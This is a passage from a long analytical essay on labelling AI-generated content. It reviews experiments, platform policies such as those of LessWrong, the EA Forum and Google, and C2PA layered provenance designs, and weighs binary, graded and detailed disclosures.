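| Assurance that people reviewed or refined the output | 21% | 12% |
| Mentions AI art, images or textures | 57% | 72% |
| Mentions AI voices | 24% | 8% |
| Mentions AI translation | 18% | 6% |

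Studio resources are a simpler explanation for the differences in the table than players forgiving AI use when developers explain it. A studio with a budget and a marketing department will write a more careful disclosure and also sell more games. It can pay for voices and translations, so it has more uses of AI to list, which makes the text longer. Some of the successful games also added their disclosures after release, when they already had buyers to reassure. The differences still fit the idea that players forgive AI use when it is explained, and Kickstarter projects with more explicit disclosures also raised more money.

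The kind of AI use may matter more than the wording of the label. Players see AI art in the first screenshot, whereas an AI translation may only make a game available to people who couldn't otherwise have played it. A player who objects to synthetic art but reads "AI translation" under the heading learns that her objection doesn't apply, which she couldn't have learned from the bare tag. That might well lead her to buy the game, but it is unknown how many players read that far.

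Only an experiment could separate the two. Valve could show some visitors the heading alone and others the heading with the developer's text, then compare what share of each group bought the game. Nobody outside Valve can run that test, and comparing successful games with failures is a poor substitute.

### AI labels on review summaries

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, describes an experiment with real buyers on a car-shopping platform in Asia. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the researchers varied the summaries of customer reviews that the platform's 152,634 users saw. Heeseung Andrew Lee, one of the four researchers, presented the results at a US Federal Trade Commission conference.

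Some users saw no summary, while others saw either a balanced summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses or one that listed only its strengths. Summaries of either kind were unlabelled, labelled "AI-Generated" or labelled "Human Editor-Generated". Each of the seven groups had about 21,000 to 23,000 users. The average car cost about $62,000.

| Summary | Label | Requests for a dealer appointment | Purchases |
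|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

The AI label on balanced summaries of a car's strengths and weaknesses raised requests for appointments by about 18% for each car viewed, but cut purchases by almost half. Choi and colleagues think shoppers assumed that AI had processed many reviews and so believed the whole summary. In their account, the strengths persuaded shoppers to visit a dealer, but the weaknesses mattered more when they had to commit $62,000.

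The results for summaries without weaknesses support this account. If shoppers simply disliked AI, the label should have reduced purchases there as well, but purchases were almost the same with it (87) as without it (85). Both effects on the balanced summaries were also stronger for cars with more reviews, where readers would expect AI to have had more information to draw on. The purchase counts are small, though, and the gap of a few dozen cars might have narrowed if the experiment had run longer.

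Choi and colleagues warn that blanket labelling rules may backfire on platforms, but the outcome could be good for shoppers. A shopper who takes a car's high running costs seriously and decides against it has lost nothing, provided the summary is accurate. The experiment also shows that a fall in sales after labelling need not mean a loss of trust. The label seems to have reduced sales because people trusted the summary it was attached to.

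### Suspicion where no label exists

Unlike Steam's players and the car shoppers, book buyers on Amazon see no label, because Amazon asks publishers about AI-generated text but does not display the answer. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined what readers do without one. He collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers, mostly the reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful, and used a language model to identify reviewers who suspected that AI had written the book. He then checked all the flagged reviews himself.

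In 38 of the reviews (4.4%), the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories, but all 13 accusations in the generative AI category concerned three titles. Some reviewers had good evidence. Buyers of gardening books, for example, pointed to an author who did not seem to exist and to photographs of the wrong plants. In 7 of the 36 reviews that Dibia could classify by evidence, the reviewer asserted that AI had written the book without giving any evidence.

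At least two accusations were false, because the books dated from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers had read them years later and found them generic. "AI-generated" seems to be turning into an ordinary insult for formulaic writing. Reviewers also use it more often against books about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book came from one of the three AI categories, compared with 4.4% for non-technical books. The AI categories may contain more AI-written books, which would make some of this difference fair. But people who write their own books about AI have no label they can use to rebut a false accusation.

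The accusations had no visible effect on sales rank. Accused books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most accused title averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, although half of its most prominent critical reviews said AI had written it. Dibia looked only at bestsellers, so his sample would exclude any books that suspicion had kept off the lists.

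If buyers could see authors' declarations of AI use, they could filter books by something better than guesswork, but only where authors had told the truth. Dibia cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels, which found that books a detector judged to contain substantial AI text were taking top positions from books without any. None of the AI books disclosed the use of AI, so a filter based on public declarations would have hidden none of them.

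## Why graded labels are rejected, and by whom

The claim that users reject nuanced labels can mean three things. Suppose a note on an article about a flood explains that the writer planned it, a chatbot drafted it and the writer rewrote half. Some readers might not want the note because they avoid anything a chatbot helped write, and better wording can't help with that. Others might like the idea of the note but scroll past it, in which case a shorter one might help. Others might read it and suspect the writer of playing down the chatbot's share, and only some form of checking would help with that.

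Opposition to graded labels often comes from people other than readers. Drafters removed the EU's two categories, and forum moderators have made some of the most detailed arguments against graded labels.

### LessWrong's blocks for AI text

LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, changed its rules on AI writing in March 2026. Its earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* let authors put AI text in a collapsible section if they labelled it. Authors who used AI elsewhere in a post had to spend at least one minute per 50 words, include nothing they hadn't verified and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators admitted that the style condition had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced very inconsistently on established users.

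Under the new rules, "LLM output" (text from a large language model) must go in a marked block that names the model.

| How the author made the text | Must it go in a block? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it | Yes |
| A model wrote it and a person edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model substantially edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model lightly edited it | No |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with a model's help | No, unless it borrows the model's phrases |
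| Computer code | No |

A detector scans the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. All of the flood writer's text would belong in a block because a chatbot wrote the first draft, however much she changed it. If she had written the draft and a chatbot had fixed a few sentences, none of the text would belong in one. In a footnote on what counts as "substantially" edited, the moderators write only that they will know it when they see it. In the comments, one moderator placed the line somewhere between suggesting changes to a few individual sentences and rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs.

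The moderators drew much of their reasoning from *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay by site member TsviBT, which argued that readers care about the mind behind a text as well as the words. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, and others can ask what they meant, press them on contradictions and remember whether they were right. TsviBT held that, as of 2025, language models had no such mental states behind their text, so nobody should share it as though a person had written it.

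The moderators' version of the argument assumes only that someone or something other than the author produced the text. They imagine a reader asking an author why he is so confident of a claim, and the author having to admit that he didn't write the sentence and isn't that confident. They argue that AI editing can cause the same problem because it adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that authors don't notice.

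Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, follows a similar rule. He himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses "I". He lets a model update the documentation for his code, but removes any reasons the model has made up for design choices.

### The request for a spectrum

Neel Nanda, a prolific author on LessWrong who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected to the new policy. He often dictates a rough draft, gives Google's Gemini the recording and samples of his past writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. By his reading, the rules would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI output, and he wrote that he would have broken the rule or posted them on a personal blog instead. He thought the policy put many kinds of assistance into one format that looked like "LLM slop which you should ignore". "Slop" is a common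 insult for low-quality AI content. He would have preferred authors to choose a tag for the whole post, with "a spectrum of options rather than a binary".

The reply was that a graded label would achieve almost none of the policy's goals. LessWrong authors often report inner experiences, such as being surprised by a result, and a model can invent these. Readers of a post labeled "50% AI written" can't tell which experiences are real. According to the reply, editing also usually can't restore the author's testimony once a model has written such a passage.

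Nanda then suggested a notice saying that he stood by the post as much as if he had written it himself. He explained that most of the phrasing was his and that he would cut any false testimony the model added. The reply was that people couldn't be trusted to judge this, that new users submitted slop with such assurances every day, and that established authors made the mistake less often but still too often. One moderator agreed that Nanda's wording was roughly the right standard and offered to check individual posts before publication.

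It turned out that the moderators had not meant the rule to cover Nanda's posts. Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, explained that he had not been thinking of transcription, and that light editing afterwards was fine. Habryka did not think any of the four posts Nanda had linked looked like slop, and all four scored zero on the site's detector. Nanda wrote that he would be reasonably happy if the policy referred to text "written or dictated by a human", and was told this seemed reasonable.

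He had asked for a scale, but a binary rule with a more generous cut-off largely satisfied him. This suggests that part of the demand for graded labels comes from authors who object to where a single cut-off places their work. But moving the cut-off doesn't help everyone. Another commenter wanted separate labels for unedited AI text, transcription, heavy AI editing, AI drafts edited by a person, and fully mixed writing.

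Nanda's fear of seeming to produce slop was harder to settle. After looking at the blocks more closely, he withdrew the word "intrusive", but he could still imagine starting to skip passages in their different font. His fear was reasonable, since another commenter half-joked that the blocks would show him whom to ignore. The moderators had made the blocks subtle so that authors would be willing to use them. As a result, several readers couldn't tell where the AI text ended, and some thought that only the paragraph with the model's name was AI-written. Adding more levels would not resolve the conflict between authors who want an inconspicuous label because they fear a stigma and readers who want an obvious one so they can avoid AI text.

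### What a percentage leaves out

The reply to Nanda is a good argument against percentages. Suppose a chatbot wrote 20 of a post's 40 sentences, scattered at random. If a reader relies on three particular sentences, there is only about a 12% chance that the author wrote all three. Blocks that mark the chatbot's sentences would show her which ones to discount, so in this respect LessWrong's binary label is more detailed than a scale for the whole post.

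Blocks work less well when human and AI contributions are interwoven. One commenter pointed out that good joint writing almost never divides into separate human and AI passages. The flood writer changed scattered clauses and paragraphs, so she would have to either put everything in a block or rewrite the parts she hadn't changed.

The testimony argument also allows for degrees. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens "quantitatively" as an author changes more of the AI text. People can also take responsibility for words they didn't write. Voters hold a politician to a speech that a speechwriter drafted, because the politician chose to deliver it. An author who has checked every sentence and would defend each one under questioning seems to be in a similar position. Reports of experience are a partial exception, since an author can adopt "I was surprised" only if it is true.

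If this is right, readers would learn much more from a short statement such as "all opinions and personal experiences here are mine" than from "50%". Such a statement gives detail without placing the text on a scale. LessWrong's moderators accept something close to it as a standard, so their main objection to it is that authors' assurances are unreliable. They don't oppose detail itself, and have considered letting authors show the prompt behind a block and how much a person edited the result, though they worry that a more complicated system would be harder for authors and readers to understand.

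### Whether authors can judge their own work

One author in the thread used much the same method as Nanda, with Anthropic's Claude cleaning up the transcripts. He said the result was no worse than his normal writing and that he hadn't noticed Claude adding or dropping points. He was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts and said he would be "very sad" to have to put it all in blocks.

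He later corrected this account. On rereading, he had found the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" and was rewriting everything by hand. He thought this was mostly not Claude's fault, because the ideas were difficult, his dictation had left out steps that other people needed, and the transcripts had seemed clear to him only because he already understood the points. They were still useful as a skeleton, but by the end he had replaced almost every sentence.

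This supports the moderators in one respect. He was honest and experienced, and if he had said he stood by the text, he would have been sincere and, by his own later judgement, mistaken. But his mistake was about whether others could follow the argument. He didn't report that Claude had given him opinions he didn't hold, which is what the testimony rule is meant to prevent. People also misjudge the clarity of drafts they write by hand. The case is therefore better evidence that authors overrate AI-assisted drafts than that they misreport how they made them.

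Moderators seem to distrust declarations of AI use more than readers do. Most participants in the American experiment on political messages believed the labels they saw, whereas moderators see submissions with false declarations every day. Seeing so many bad posts may bias moderators, but it also gives them much more evidence than readers have. If heavy users of AI often declare themselves light users, readers are wrong to take a middle label at face value.

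### The EA Forum's two policies

Moderators of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, considered banning AI text, but some authors find it helpful and some readers don't mind it. They also considered leaving everything to readers' votes, but readers were spending time on posts that looked worth reading and turned out to contain only a few bullet points' worth of ideas. The moderators settled on what they called the "liberal" option, under which authors had to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post, moderators would reduce the visibility of low-quality posts, and readers would decide what to read.

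When the moderators asked for declarations, some people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary ones. Others posted low-effort AI text under a notice claiming they had substantially edited and endorsed it. On 3 July 2026 the moderators stopped asking for declarations and began labelling posts with scores from Pangram, the detector that Substack also uses.

| | LessWrong, from March 2026 | EA Forum, first policy | EA Forum, from July 2026 |
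|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the label | The author, with a detector as a check | The author | A detector; authors can dispute the result |
| What it describes | Individual passages | The whole post | The whole post |
| Possible values | In a block or not | A sentence or more of the author's choosing | No label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written" |

The EA Forum's moderators adopted a graded label, a four-step scale that software could apply, because they had stopped believing detailed disclosures. Distrust of authors was a reason here to prefer a graded label to a detailed one, though the two are often treated as one thing.

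The moderators use broad bands so that they don't have to rely on Pangram being exactly right, and they set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the label while a post is still a draft, which is fair to honest authors but lets others reword their text until the label changes.

The bands also don't show which passages the author wrote. David Crotty, an editor at The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, describes a colleague who ran a report through Pangram, which correctly put the AI share at 9% but flagged the wrong passages. A score like that may be good enough to assign a whole post to a band, but it would be useless for deciding which sentences are testimony.

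### Readers who object to any use of AI

For some readers, the level of AI use doesn't matter. The Scholarly Kitchen once illustrated an interview with an AI-generated image supplied by the interviewees. According to Crotty, the response was quick and largely furious, and nobody seemed interested in the interview. He thought the picture was unremarkable and guessed that most readers wouldn't have given it a second thought without the "AI-generated" label. The blog replaced it with a duller picture made by a person.

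Complaints that other posts "seem" AI-written have since risen from about one a month to several a day, some of them about posts that Crotty had edited and added to himself. He suspects that readers use the accusation to dismiss arguments they dislike. One commenter on his article uses AI several times a day, including for that comment, but won't read a blog post whose title sounds AI-written, because such a title suggests the author made no effort.

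These reactions are not evidence against graded labels in particular. AI made the whole image, so an accurate graded label would have put it at the top level and probably caused the same anger. The people who wrote in were also self-selected. In experiments, an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of news by only a few per cent of the scale, so readers this hostile are probably a vocal minority. These readers only need to know whether AI was used, and the most useful label for them might be one that marks wholly human work. One LessWrong member who opposed the new policy proposed an optional "LLM Free" category that readers could filter by.

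Many people who complain about AI content object to something other than its origin. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop" between January 2023 and October 2025, and classed 305 as describing defects in the content. Visible faults such as merged bodies came up 108 times, depictions of cruelty or other wrongdoing 92 times, and the content's non-human origin 35 times. In one example of the last group, commenters liked a picture's message of acceptance for trans children but wanted a human artist to redraw it.

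Some posters defended AI content that they enjoyed, and one creator objected to calling work "slop" when a person had put intensive creative labour into it. People were evidently making distinctions that the label "AI-generated" does not capture. Li and Banks conclude that platforms' binary labels give users too little information to act on their own values. That is plausible, but the posts they quote are mostly about bad content and unwanted recommendations rather than labels. A six-step scale of AI involvement would not warn users about upsetting content, such as a cartoon cat being mistreated.

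The sample came from forums for discussing such content, and one researcher did the coding, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Li and Banks expect some complaints about visible faults to fade as the tools improve. If so, a larger share of the remaining objections will be about origin, which a label can address.

### Readers who want to know different things

Even readers who accept some AI use can find a graded label unhelpful, because it may measure something they don't care about. One commenter on the EA Forum would want no notice on a post if AI had done most of the brainstorming, research and structuring, as long as the author had written the words. If AI had written half the words, he would want to know at the top and probably wouldn't read the post. He values direct contact with another person and trusts readers' votes to expose bad research. A commenter on LessWrong cared much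 more about whether a post's facts and arguments came from AI than about who had written the sentences, because language models still make too many mistakes.

A single scale has to rank AI research and AI prose, so one of these two readers will find it misleading. Both forums side with the first reader, because their rules cover wording and exempt research. This choice may partly reflect what moderators can check, as well as what readers want to know, since detectors respond only to wording.

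Neither reader rejects nuance. Each wants one particular fact, and a scale that combines it with others makes that fact harder to recover.

### The cost of reading a disclosure

Before the EA Forum's moderators automated their labels, some complaints were about having to read them. One commenter disliked having to skip a sentence at the top of many posts, especially when the author had used AI only for feedback and copy-editing. He thought an essay's first line should draw readers in, and suggested allowing the notice elsewhere. A moderator replied that disclosure is for the reader's benefit, and that someone who learns halfway through that a post is AI-written has already wasted time.

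Notices take little time to read. At 250 words a minute, a 25-word notice takes six seconds, or two minutes over 20 posts, which is less than a reader would save by avoiding one unwanted five-minute post. The irritation probably comes from notices that tell readers nothing they care about, and unnecessary disclosures made it worse. Six seconds would be far too long on a social media feed, where people may look at a post for only two or three seconds, and Instagram's figures show that users hardly ever open a fuller note.

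The people who found the notices tiresome proposed graded labels instead. One wanted colour codes with an optional footnote, though a moderator thought new users wouldn't understand colours without text. Another suggested "LLM usage: zero/minimal/moderate/major", which readers could open for more detail. Limited attention is a good reason not to put paragraphs on the label itself, but one word from a four-step scale takes no longer to read than "AI-generated".

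### Ambiguous labels and detailed labels

Another worry is that labels less definite than a plain tag drive people away. Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiments, reported in *The paradox of AI content labeling*. They showed short videos to 760 people in China, 371 in a simulation of the video site Bilibili and 389 in a simulation of the Chinese version of TikTok. Each participant saw three videos with no label, a clear label ("Content generated by AI") or an ambiguous one ("Suspected AI, please verify"). Participants then rated statements such as "I will refuse to accept some similar content on social media" from 1 to 7.

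| Label | Average avoidance, first experiment | Average avoidance, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 3.23 |
| Clear | 3.67 | Not significantly different from no label |
| Ambiguous | 4.05 | 4.45 |

The ambiguous label increased avoidance in both experiments. In the second, the effect was large by the usual standards, at 0.88 standard deviations compared with no label and 0.85 compared with the clear label. The clear label may have had a small effect in the first experiment, where the reported p-value of 0.141 seems to include a correction for three comparisons and would be just under 0.05 without it.

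Gong and colleagues attribute the avoidance to discomfort. In their account, people expect a video to be what it seems, the label casts doubt on that without settling it, and scrolling on is easier than checking. Participants who saw the ambiguous label reported more confusion and discomfort, and those who reported more also avoided more. However, the researchers asked about these feelings and avoidance in the same session, so wanting to avoid the video could partly explain the reported feelings. The answers also describe what people intended to do, which may differ from how they scroll.

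The ambiguous label in these experiments gives less information than the clear one, because it leaves open whether AI was involved at all and viewers have to work that out themselves. "Ambiguous" here therefore does not mean "detailed". A label such as "real footage, AI voice-over" would be more detailed than "Content generated by AI" and at least as definite. In the first experiment, participants rated their certainty about how the video was made at 5.60 out of 7 with the clear label and 3.76 with the ambiguous one. A good detailed label might well raise certainty above 5.60, but the experiments didn't include one.

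Some graded labels could have a similar effect to the ambiguous label, "Suspected AI". "AI-assisted" covers everything from corrected grammar to a chatbot's full draft, so viewers may wonder how much AI did. It isn't clear that this would put them off as much as "Suspected AI", which raises doubt about whether the video is genuine.

Gong and colleagues recommend that platforms use binary labels and show them only when their software is highly confident. Their results support the second part, since a platform that shows users its own uncertainty seems to lose viewers. They don't support choosing two levels over four, because the experiments tested no labels with an intermediate level. The advice also carries a risk, because a platform could state a doubtful guess as fact to avoid putting people off, and the people it misled would have no warning. The EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label presents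 a detector's estimate as a firm statement.

### Readers who ask for more detail

When researchers ask people directly, most want more information. Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency is More Than a Label*, ran focus groups with 21 Dutch citizens about AI in the news and found strong demand for clear, visible and detailed disclosure. Participants wanted a reference to AI alongside the author and publication details, and preferred logos or watermarks in contrasting colours that were hard to miss. Similarly, 22 of 34 participants in a study by Prajod and colleagues chose the detailed disclosure.

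Larger surveys at least show support for disclosure. Trusting News, which advises journalists on earning trust, ran surveys with a group of newsrooms, and 93.8% of respondents wanted journalists to disclose AI use. Among other things, they wanted to know why the journalists had decided to use it. The organisation's *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* reports that people always seem to want more information with a notice of AI use.

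This evidence counts against the claim that readers don't want detail, but it has limits. A sample of twenty-one people can show what some readers want, but not how common that wish is. People who agree to discuss disclosure for an hour or more are also likely to care about it more than people glancing at a headline. And some of the "detail" that Cools and colleagues describe is modest, such as the phrase "generated by AI" beside the author's name.

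Helberger and colleagues go further and call for labels that show how much AI was involved. They also want to tell readers what sources informed the AI's output and which editorial standards apply. They make a strong case against the plain tag, but they have less evidence that readers would use a more detailed label.

These readers and researchers ask largely about who is responsible, why the newsroom used AI and where the information came from, rather than how much AI was used. Labeling the flood article Level 4 rather than Level 5 doesn't tell a reader which editor checked it.

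## Designs that join a short tag to fuller detail

Some readers want a full account of how AI was used in an article, while others dislike reading even one sentence about it. A layered label shows everyone a few words or an icon and lets those who want more open the rest, so it could suit both groups. But readers have to notice the short part, and the detail informs only those who open it.

### What readers see and what software reads

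C2PA, the group behind Content Credentials, recommends showing a file's history at four levels. Suppose the generator that made the flood writer's picture signed the file, and the site that publishes her article can read the record. The levels would then work like this:

1. An icon or a few words beside the picture tell readers that a record exists. If the law requires an AI notice, it can go here.
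2. A click or tap opens a short summary, with the signer, the date and the fact that the picture came from an image generator.
3. A further click opens the full history, including later edits and any other files that went into the picture.
4. A separate tool shows journalists, forensic experts and lawyers all the technical data.

A software filter could act on a detail from the third level, such as an edit to one region, even if the reader sees only the icon. This works only for fields with fixed values, such as C2PA's standard categories of edits.

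C2PA warns against a bare "Made with AI" and discourages labels such as "AI-edited" unless verifiable information about what AI changed comes with them.

### Layered labels in use

In July 2026 Google added a section called "How this ad was made" to My Ad Center, a panel that people open through the three-dot menu or info icon on ads in Search, YouTube and Discover. *Expanding AI transparency in ads* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Google fills in the section automatically for ads made with its own AI tools, and that other advertisers can declare their AI use with a new control. Engadget's *AI-generated ads on Google will hopefully get disclosures soon* interprets this control as optional.

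Google's help page *AI Transparency in ads* calls these notices "post-click" disclosures. A viewer opens the ad's menu and chooses "How this ad was made", which appears only if AI created or edited material in the ad. Some ads also carry a visible label where local law requires one, but otherwise nothing on the ad prompts viewers to look. Google says the panel explains how the ad was created and whether AI was involved, which may amount to little more than a yes-or-no tag two clicks away.

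Other platforms display a short tag that viewers can select for more detail. For *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, researchers shared one AI image with Content Credentials on five platforms. LinkedIn automatically displayed the Content Credentials icon, which opened the record when selected. In the Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube examples, the uploader first opted in to an AI label, which viewers could select for more information.

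Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* describes an icon on an image that shows the image's history when a viewer hovers over it. Adobe also makes a browser extension for inspecting credentials across the web. It had about 6,000 users in June 2026, according to *Adobe Content Authenticity*, a page on the extension tracker ExtScope. But IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in *C2PA content credentials* that only 15 of the 6,845 images it checked carried a C2PA record.

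### How many people open the second layer

The case for layering as a way to inform ordinary readers depends on how often they open these panels, but neither Google nor Adobe seems to have published that figure. Meta is a rare exception, and its figure for Instagram is discouraging, at about one interaction for every 17,000 times a label appeared. People report more interest than that. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) describes a CNET survey in which 30% of American adults who use social media said they looked for AI labels when judging images or videos.

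Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms* (2025) reports the most detailed test of a layered design, an icon on news photographs that opens a panel showing the photographer, the camera, any edits and the outlet's checks. The organisation, which promotes Content Credentials in newsrooms, and the broadcaster TV 2 tested the design on 2,032 people. Sixty per cent did not notice the icon, and 28% specifically identified it. When asked what it meant, 79% correctly said that it offered more information about the content. Seventy-two per cent found the panel useful for judging authenticity, but the test did not measure how many people would have opened it on their own.

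The icon leaves most readers uninformed. Of 1,000 readers, about 280 would spot it. If one in ten of those opened the panel, a generous guess compared with Meta's figure, 28 would see the details. Media Cluster Norway considers the icon close to a good balance between visibility and distraction, which may be true for a newsroom that doesn't want to spoil its pictures.

A detail panel can be useful even if few people open it. A rival journalist or a local resident might open it, recognise a false statement and report it, which nobody could do if there were no statement to check. Low opening rates are therefore a weaker objection to layering when its purpose is accountability. But anything most readers need to know, such as the fact that a photorealistic scene never happened, has to go in the first layer.

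### Icons and text in advertising

A 2026 experiment on video ads compared an icon against text as the first layer. Marketing Dive reports that the advertising research company MediaScience ran it with MediaPet, its own AI video platform, and the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute for Marketing Science at Adelaide University. Marketing Dive does not name a funder, but MediaScience's AI video business gives it an interest in showing that labels don't harm ads.

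The 900 American participants saw an ad with one of four labels or none.

| Label | Realised the ad was AI-made | Liked the ad | Positive attitude to the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 63% | 51% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 56% | 44% |
| Text in seconds 1–3 | 46% | 70% | 51% |
| Text in seconds 4–6 | 40% | 70% | 49% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 69% | 49% |

Since 36% recognised the AI ad without help, a label could inform only the other 64%. Continuous text seems to have informed about a fifth of them and the icon about 3%. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 180 people, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 10 points. The gain from continuous text is probably real, but the icon's two-point gain could be chance, as could the lower liking and brand scores in the icon group.

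Participants preferred the icon to the other labels by 13 percentage points, although it informed them least. MediaScience's founder, Duane Varan, thinks people could learn what the icon means but that advertisers need to use text at first. In the Commission's tests, the EU icon also worked better with a word beside it. Even with continuous text, however, half the viewers were unaware, and people outside a study may pay less attention.

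### Tests of provenance panels

Researchers have also tested the second layer by showing it already open. In an early experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States and Britain to judge images and videos in a mock Twitter feed. Participants saw the feed first without information about each item's origin, then with it. According to a later paper's summary, the information helped them recognise manipulated content but also reduced their trust in credible sources. Because everyone saw the plain feed first, some of the change could be due to practice.

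The BBC then studied what a panel should contain. *Media Provenance* (Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues) reports a survey of 200 people and interviews with 15. Of those surveyed, 76% preferred a medium amount of information, and people liked drop-down panels that kept them on the same page. The effect on trust was mostly neutral. In a separate BBC trial, 83% trusted the media more after seeing its credentials. But *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024) describes the trial's 1,200 participants as self-selecting, and they answered only three multiple-choice questions.

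The largest test found that more detail increased trust. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States previews of news articles from their own countries. The table gives the average gains over previews without provenance information, on seven-point scales.

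| Shown under the image | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the image's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials logo | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source, date, place and edits | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full details, including verification | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The panels did not require a click, so the larger gains apply only to people who read the details. If one reader in 100 opened a panel and the rest saw only the logo, the average gain in trust would be about 0.134 points, almost the same as with the logo alone. Among Americans, the logo alone produced no gain.

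Trattner and colleagues used only stock and editorial images and deliberately left out AI-generated ones. The panels therefore described photographers and checks rather than a chatbot's work, which probably explains why detail raised trust here but lowered it in some experiments on AI-written news. The researchers also made up some details they could not find and used the same placeholder text for the edits. Participants could not have known this, and the extra detail still raised their trust, so a dishonest outlet could presumably get the same benefit.

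### Crediting the altered region

A layered label can show where AI changed an image as well as whether it did. C2PA suggests highlighting the altered part of a picture or frames of a video, because the name of an edit often doesn't tell viewers whether it changed the meaning. LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed*, a prototype from November 2026, applies this to a social media feed. The creator names the technique and its purpose and outlines the region that AI affected. Viewers can click the label to see these details or switch on a mode that blurs the outlined regions and covers them with the creator's explanation. Shared posts are blurred by default.

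Hiding only the outlined AI-generated parts of an image could give readers a more precise filter than hiding whole posts. A viewer who objects to a synthetic sky could still see the real street below it. This depends on accurate outlines, though, and LeeYouk found that creators often got them wrong. Fifteen creators played the editor of an online magazine and credited three images each, using emails that told them how AI had been used. One image, of an airstrike that had not happened, was entirely AI-generated. Six creators outlined nearly all of it, three outlined part of it and six drew nothing. Nine chose "scene simulation" as the technique, two chose "visual enhancement", and one chose "audio cleanup".

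These creators had the facts in front of them and nothing to gain by hiding them. Real creators would work from memory and might want to look better, so their records would probably be less reliable. Crediting the three images took a median of about 17 minutes, and eight of the 15 said that such detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future. The study also cannot show how many viewers would open the records on their own, because they were following a checklist that required it.

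### Labels scaled to risk

Another approach is to make the first layer more prominent when the content could do more harm. Google already does this for political advertising. Advertisers must declare synthetic content that matters to the claims in an election ad, and for some formats they must also put a notice in the ad where people are likely to see it. Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) suggests wording such as "This image does not depict real events," which would suit the writer's flooded street.

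The public also seems to favour more disclosure for some uses of AI than for others. In the MediaScience study, 60% wanted disclosure if AI simulated people, 45% if it produced voices and 21% if it adjusted colour or lighting. In the Norwegian test, however, 49% wanted provenance information on all images and videos, while 40% wanted it specifically on content whose credibility was in question.

Reserving prominent labels for risky content would mean fewer of them, which might help people keep noticing them. But someone has to judge the risk, and under Google's rule the advertiser does so first, by ticking a box. The design also doesn't help readers who want to avoid harmless AI illustrations.

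### Showing evidence for claims

Readers who care mainly about accuracy may not need an AI label. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose showing a score for how much evidence supports a text, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Their software splits the text into factual claims, searches the web for each one and gives more weight to reputable sites that closely match the claim. It also generates five answers to the same question and lowers the score if they contradict each other.

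In a study with 81 participants, people who saw no signal could not tell true summaries from fluent fabrications. With the evidence display, participants rated true summaries 4.15 points higher than false ones. But the researchers had set the display by hand so that it was always right. When they ran the actual software on 200 AI answers, 41 of them false, it did little better than chance, scoring a true answer above a false one about 54% of the time.

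The study supports the idea that readers would use a reliable signal, but the software does not yet provide one. For now, links that the flood writer chose herself, such as ones to rainfall records, might be more useful, though they would not show who wrote the sentences, which some readers want to know.

### Marks for human-made work

Marks such as the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" certification label human-made work instead of AI-generated content. Miotto and Helberger point to earlier research suggesting that labels on some human-made content may keep people from becoming too sceptical of everything online. A mark could also help authors whom readers falsely accuse of using AI.

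However, a mark could cast doubt on unmarked work. If people came to expect a camera's signed record with every genuine photograph, almost all the images IPTC checked would look suspicious. The mark also wouldn't help people who produce mixed work, such as the flood writer.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which thirty people looked at real and AI-generated faces labelled "Made by a human", "Made with AI" or not at all, while equipment recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Their brain responses were equivalent for real and AI faces but varied with the label. Labels that contradicted a face's true origin also seemed to make people reassess the face. Viewers may sometimes sense that a label is false, but the sample was small and this is weak protection against a false claim.

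### False declarations

The designs address different failures, and most leave at least one important failure untouched.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
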